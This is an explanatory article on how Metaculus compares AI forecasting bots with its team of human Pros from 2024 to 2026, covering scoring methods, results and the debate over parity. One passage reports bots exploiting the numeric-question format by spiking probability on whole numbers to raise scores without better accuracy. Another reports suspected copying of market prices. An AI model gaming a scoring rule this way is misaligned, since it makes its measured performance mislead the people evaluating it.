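Figures for individual projects are more recent. The respiratory team fell from eight Pros to five in its third season, and Metaculus has used teams of ten to compare people with AI forecasters. A team of ten means the pool had at least ten members at the time, but adding the teams together would count some Pros more than once because they work on several projects.

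## Pros as the human standard for AI forecasters, 2024 to 2026

Metaculus also measures AI forecasters against its Pros. It runs tournaments in which bots compete for prizes, and gives some of the same questions to a team of ten Pros for comparison. The first tournament opened on 8 July 2024 with more than 300 yes/no questions and $30,000 in prizes, according to Metaculus' *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking*. Metaculus called the series the AI Forecasting Benchmark until February 2026, when it launched FutureEval, a programme that includes the tournaments and a running leaderboard of AI models.

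All the questions are about events that have not happened yet, so a model can't have learned the answers in training.

### How the comparison works

In the spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions. Metaculus drew 100 questions for the Pros at random from the weekly batches, with some scheduling constraints, and could score 99 of them.

The Pros had three days to forecast each question. They could see one another's forecasts and discuss them in comments, but Metaculus hid both from the bots to prevent copying. The bots forecast during the last hour and a half of those three days, and Metaculus hid their forecasts too.

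Metaculus then combines each side's forecasts into one team forecast. On yes/no questions, it takes the median. On multiple-choice questions, it takes the median for each option and rescales the medians to add up to 100%. On numeric questions, it averages the forecasters' probability distributions.

All ten Pros are on the Pro team. Metaculus chooses the ten bots by ranking all the bots on questions that the Pros did not receive. Choosing the best ten of 173 bots on the shared questions would partly reward luck on those questions and make the bot team look better than it was. The Pros, too, earned their places on other, earlier questions.

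The 2024 rules allowed smaller bot teams. In the last quarter of that year, the team was a single bot, pgodzinai, because adding others lowered the team's score on the bot-only questions. Since early 2025, the bot team has had ten members.

### Spot peer and head-to-head scores

Metaculus ranks individuals by their spot peer scores, taken at the moment when each question closes. To compare the teams, it uses a head-to-head score, which is a spot peer score with only two participants:

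head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

Both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. Suppose the bots forecast 70% and the Pros forecast 80%. If the event happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.7/0.8), or about −13. If it does not, they score 100 × ln(0.3/0.2), or about +41. If the true probability were 80%, the bots would lose about 2.6 points per question on average.

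On a numeric question, the formula uses the height of each team's probability curve at the value that occurred. Metaculus halves ordinary peer scores on numeric questions to keep them on a similar scale to scores on other questions. Head-to-head scores follow the peer formula, so they should be halved too. If the Pros' curve were twice as high as the bots' at the value that occurred, halving would give the bots a score of about −35 rather than −69.

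### The results so far

Negative scores mean that the bots did worse than the Pros:

| Round | Bot team's head-to-head score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 (calculated from p = 0.935) |

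*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, gives the most recent result. The Pros finished ahead in all six rounds, but their lead in the last two was tiny. Metaculus also held a bot tournament in fall 2025, but the series has no Pro comparison for it.

If every question had a true probability of 50% and the Pros always forecast 50%, bots that forecast 21% half the time and 79% the other half would score −20. Bots that split their forecasts between 42% and 58% would score −1.25, and bots that split them between 46% and 54% would score −0.26.

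Metaculus examined why the Pros were ahead in Q4 2024. Both sides were well calibrated, meaning events they called 70% likely happened about 70% of the time. But the Pros were better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Their average forecast was 44 percentage points higher for events that happened than for events that did not, compared with 26 points for pgodzinai.

The gap between Pros and bots then widened in 2025, although the bots were probably improving. A simple Metaculus bot that used GPT-4o throughout fell from 4th of 55 in Q3 2024 to 82nd of 96 in Q2 2025 as stronger bots entered.

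One likely reason for the wider gap is that Metaculus added numeric and multiple-choice questions in Q1 2025. Wilson and Bash reported that the bot team scored −37.5 on multiple-choice questions that quarter and −9.8 on yes/no questions. The Pros may also have improved. They had practised working together and had better AI research tools, though the Pros Metaculus asked said the practice had helped more. The human standard is therefore a team of people who can use AI, and it may keep rising as the tools improve.

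By spring 2026 the bots had become much better at every type of question:

| Question type | Bot team's score, Q2 2025 | Bot team's score, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | −14.8 | −2.51 |
| Multiple-choice | −32.9 | −5.02 |
| Numeric | −23.2 | +3.47 |

The smaller share of multiple-choice questions in the spring round explains almost none of the improvement. With the Q2 2025 mix of questions, the spring score would have been about −1.6.

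The bots' lead on numeric questions is less solid because it comes from fewer than 30 questions and the software may have helped them. When an outcome could only be a whole number, some bot makers had their bots put all the probability on whole numbers, which raised their scores without making the forecasts more accurate. A person would have had to draw a spike at each whole number by hand. Metaculus changes the question format when it finds this happening. It also rejects numeric forecasts that put almost no probability in the allowed range, so the bots avoid the penalty for their worst answers.

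The bots have improved partly because of newer models and partly because of better scaffolding, the software that guides a model through searches, repeated forecasts and checks. A simple Metaculus bot with a single prompt came second of 96 in Q2 2025, but the best bot of that kind came 18th of 173 in spring 2026.

### What a small lead shows

The Pros' summer lead is almost no evidence that they are better (p = 0.935). If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time.

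The summer result doesn't show that the teams are equal either, because its interval is consistent with a real lead of about six points for either team. The summer score is closer to zero than the spring score, but its interval is wider, so it measures the gap less precisely. The change between the two rounds was not significant (p = 0.784), so there is no good evidence that the bots improved.

The p-values in Metaculus's reports are not all comparable. The spring figure of 0.247 comes from a one-sided test, which checks only whether the Pros were better. The two-sided test used in summer would have given about 0.49.

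Neither the Q4 2024 result (p = 0.079) nor the spring 2026 result was statistically significant, but they mean very different things. The Q4 2024 interval included a Pro lead of almost 19 points. One reader who skimmed that report wrote that they had taken "not with statistical significance" to mean that the bots were nearly as good as the Pros. The spring 2026 result does support something like that conclusion, because its interval makes a Pro lead of more than about five points unlikely.

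If scores continued to vary as much as they did in spring, Metaculus would need about 800 shared questions to distinguish a lead of 1.25 points from chance. The Pros answer about 100 per round.

Scores vary so much because a bad forecast can score well by luck. In Q4 2024 one question was whether Nvidia would be the world's most valuable company at the end of the year. The Pros knew it was worth $3.6 trillion and forecast 72%. The bot used an incorrect value of $1.2 trillion and forecast 3%. Nvidia did not finish first, and the bot gained 124 points. On another question, about temperatures in Miami and Anchorage, the bot forecast 12% and the Pros 86%. The answer was yes, and the bot lost 197 points.

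In spring the Pro team outscored the bots on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, which brought the average difference in score close to zero.

### Team results and individual rankings

The Pros have a clearer lead when Metaculus ranks them and the bots as individuals on the shared questions. They took all the top ten places in Q1 and Q2 2025 and nine in spring 2026. In summer, according to Wilson, they took six, including the first four.

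The bots do better as a team partly because combining their forecasts cancels some of their mistakes. In spring the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while the team of ten scored −1.25. But adding weaker bots makes the team worse. In summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. The Pros may gain less from being combined, since they have already read one another's comments and corrected some of their errors.

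The individual ranking also depends on how many questions a forecaster answers, because Metaculus ranks forecasters by total score. The bot Preseen-Chestnut came 15th in spring after answering only 71 of the 99 questions. It would have come fifth by average score, although that average was very uncertain because it covered so few questions.

Places in the ranking can also exaggerate small differences. In spring, the Pro in ninth place averaged 20.57 points and the bot in tenth averaged 20.49. With 173 bots competing, a few will do well by luck, which is why Metaculus considers the team comparison more rigorous. The individual ranking is still useful to someone choosing between a single Pro and a single bot.

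### Have the best bots caught up with the best people?

In November 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional forecasting questions. He had been a little more cautious in July, when he wrote in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) that the best bots and the best people were too close to tell apart, with bots perhaps slightly better in finance and people slightly better elsewhere.

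His November claim cites ForecastBench, a test run by the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute, and the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament. Neither uses the panel of Pros:

| Comparison | Who the humans are | How they forecast |
|---|---|---|
| FutureEval | Ten Pros | As a team, on new questions each round |
| ForecastBench | Superforecasters | Mostly alone, in a single round in 2024 |
| Metaculus Cup | Anyone who enters | Individually, with updates while each question is open |

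The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, had a one-sided p-value of 0.41. It also ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, which no AI system had done before. These questions often require judgement about one-off events, while ForecastBench generates its other questions automatically from data such as share prices. The institute said the results fitted parity better than a clear AI lead.

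Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) disputes the comparison. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the answer, but its main objection is sound. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in July 2024 and compares them with AI forecasts on later questions using a statistical adjustment, which it warns becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and updated little, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

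Good Judgment also suspects that some AI systems mostly copy market prices. The institute had found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. A separate analysis, *The Copier Line*, found that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the market price and that none demonstrably beat it. A system that copies an accurate market price could match a superforecaster without telling clients anything they couldn't look up. This is less of a problem on FutureEval because Metaculus tries to limit questions with close equivalents on other forecasting sites or in financial markets.

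In the Metaculus Cup, bots have competed directly with people. A bot from the company Preseen came third in the spring 2026 Cup, behind two humans. Robert de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that on 20 August, with the summer Cup still running, bots held first place and five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with Preseen, but he described such placings as "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head tests. A Cup has only about fifty questions. It also scores forecasts over each question's lifetime, which should favour bots because they can keep checking the news without tiring.

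The Cup's human field is also very mixed. One of Metaculus's simple bots came 33rd of 1,130 entrants in the spring Cup, in the top 3%, but it was also 33rd among the 54 who forecast on more than three quarters of the questions, which is below the middle (*AI Forecasting in 2026*, Metaculus, 2026). The second ranking is more relevant to a comparison with Pros.

According to that review, earlier claims of parity are doubtful because most came from backtesting, in which researchers ask a model about past events and try to keep the answers from it. Search results can give away the outcome. One study reported that a model had beaten the crowd, though not a group of superforecasters or Pros, on 177 old Metaculus questions, but an informal test on other questions did not reproduce the result.

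Good Judgment supports its case by quoting Metaculus's statement that the Pros had led every quarterly comparison "by a large margin". That statement was fair for 2024 and the first half of 2025, but the two 2026 results have made it out of date. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), which gives the spring analysis, came out only on 2 September.

FutureEval's model leaderboard still shows a larger gap because it tests AI models using a single standard prompt, rather than testing the best specialised bots. In May 2026 the best model was about 16 peer-score points behind the Pros, and Metaculus projected from a straight-line trend that models tested this way would pass the Pros around June 2027. The projection does not cover the specialised bots, which had almost closed the gap by spring 2026.

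Alexander's "equal" is therefore plausible for a team of the best bots, but no result against the Pros supports "beat". FutureEval tests only questions that normally resolve within a few months, so parity there doesn't show that bots would match Pros on the budgets, long-run trends and rare disasters that clients have asked about.

### What parity would mean for the Pros' paid work

The clearest advantage of bots is price. Alexander asked a FutureSearch system how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The system took five minutes, cost $8, and gave a 7% chance, citing 212 sources. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%, depending on how she read the question. Nobody will know for years which answer was best, but Alexander points out that few people would pay a team of superforecasters tens of thousands of dollars to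 answer such a question.

If bots are about as accurate as Pros, a client with hundreds of routine questions has little reason to pay people to answer them all. Bots also make it practical to ask many follow-up questions. De Neufville wrote that an AI system can do research and analysis in half an hour that would take him a week. He thinks a probability alone is of limited use to decision-makers, who also need to know why something is likely and what would change that. People can provide this too, but he thinks they are often too slow and expensive.

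FutureEval scores only the numbers, so it does not test how well Pros or bots explain their forecasts, which is part of what Metaculus selects Pros for. A bot can produce a long explanation with many citations, but one wrong fact can ruin the reasoning, as the Nvidia forecast shows. Bot makers have also reported software errors that mixed up units, and bots that treated open questions as settled and gave near-certain answers. A human reviewer could catch many such mistakes before a client relied on them.

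Clients may also need human forecasters for questions about the effects of a decision. A conditional question asks how likely something is if something else happens first, such as how crime would change if a city cut its police budget. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions in about late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts who spoke to Alexander a year later thought that AI had improved but was still behind top superforecasters. Alexander also reports that both top human forecasters and AI systems have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would advance.

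Good Judgment uses AI for tasks such as generating questions and writing reports, but it always keeps people involved in client work. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) argues for combining superforecasters with AI. Under a similar arrangement at Metaculus, bots could produce most of the routine forecasts, while Pros checked the reasoning and spent their time on questions where the bots disagree or have no track record.
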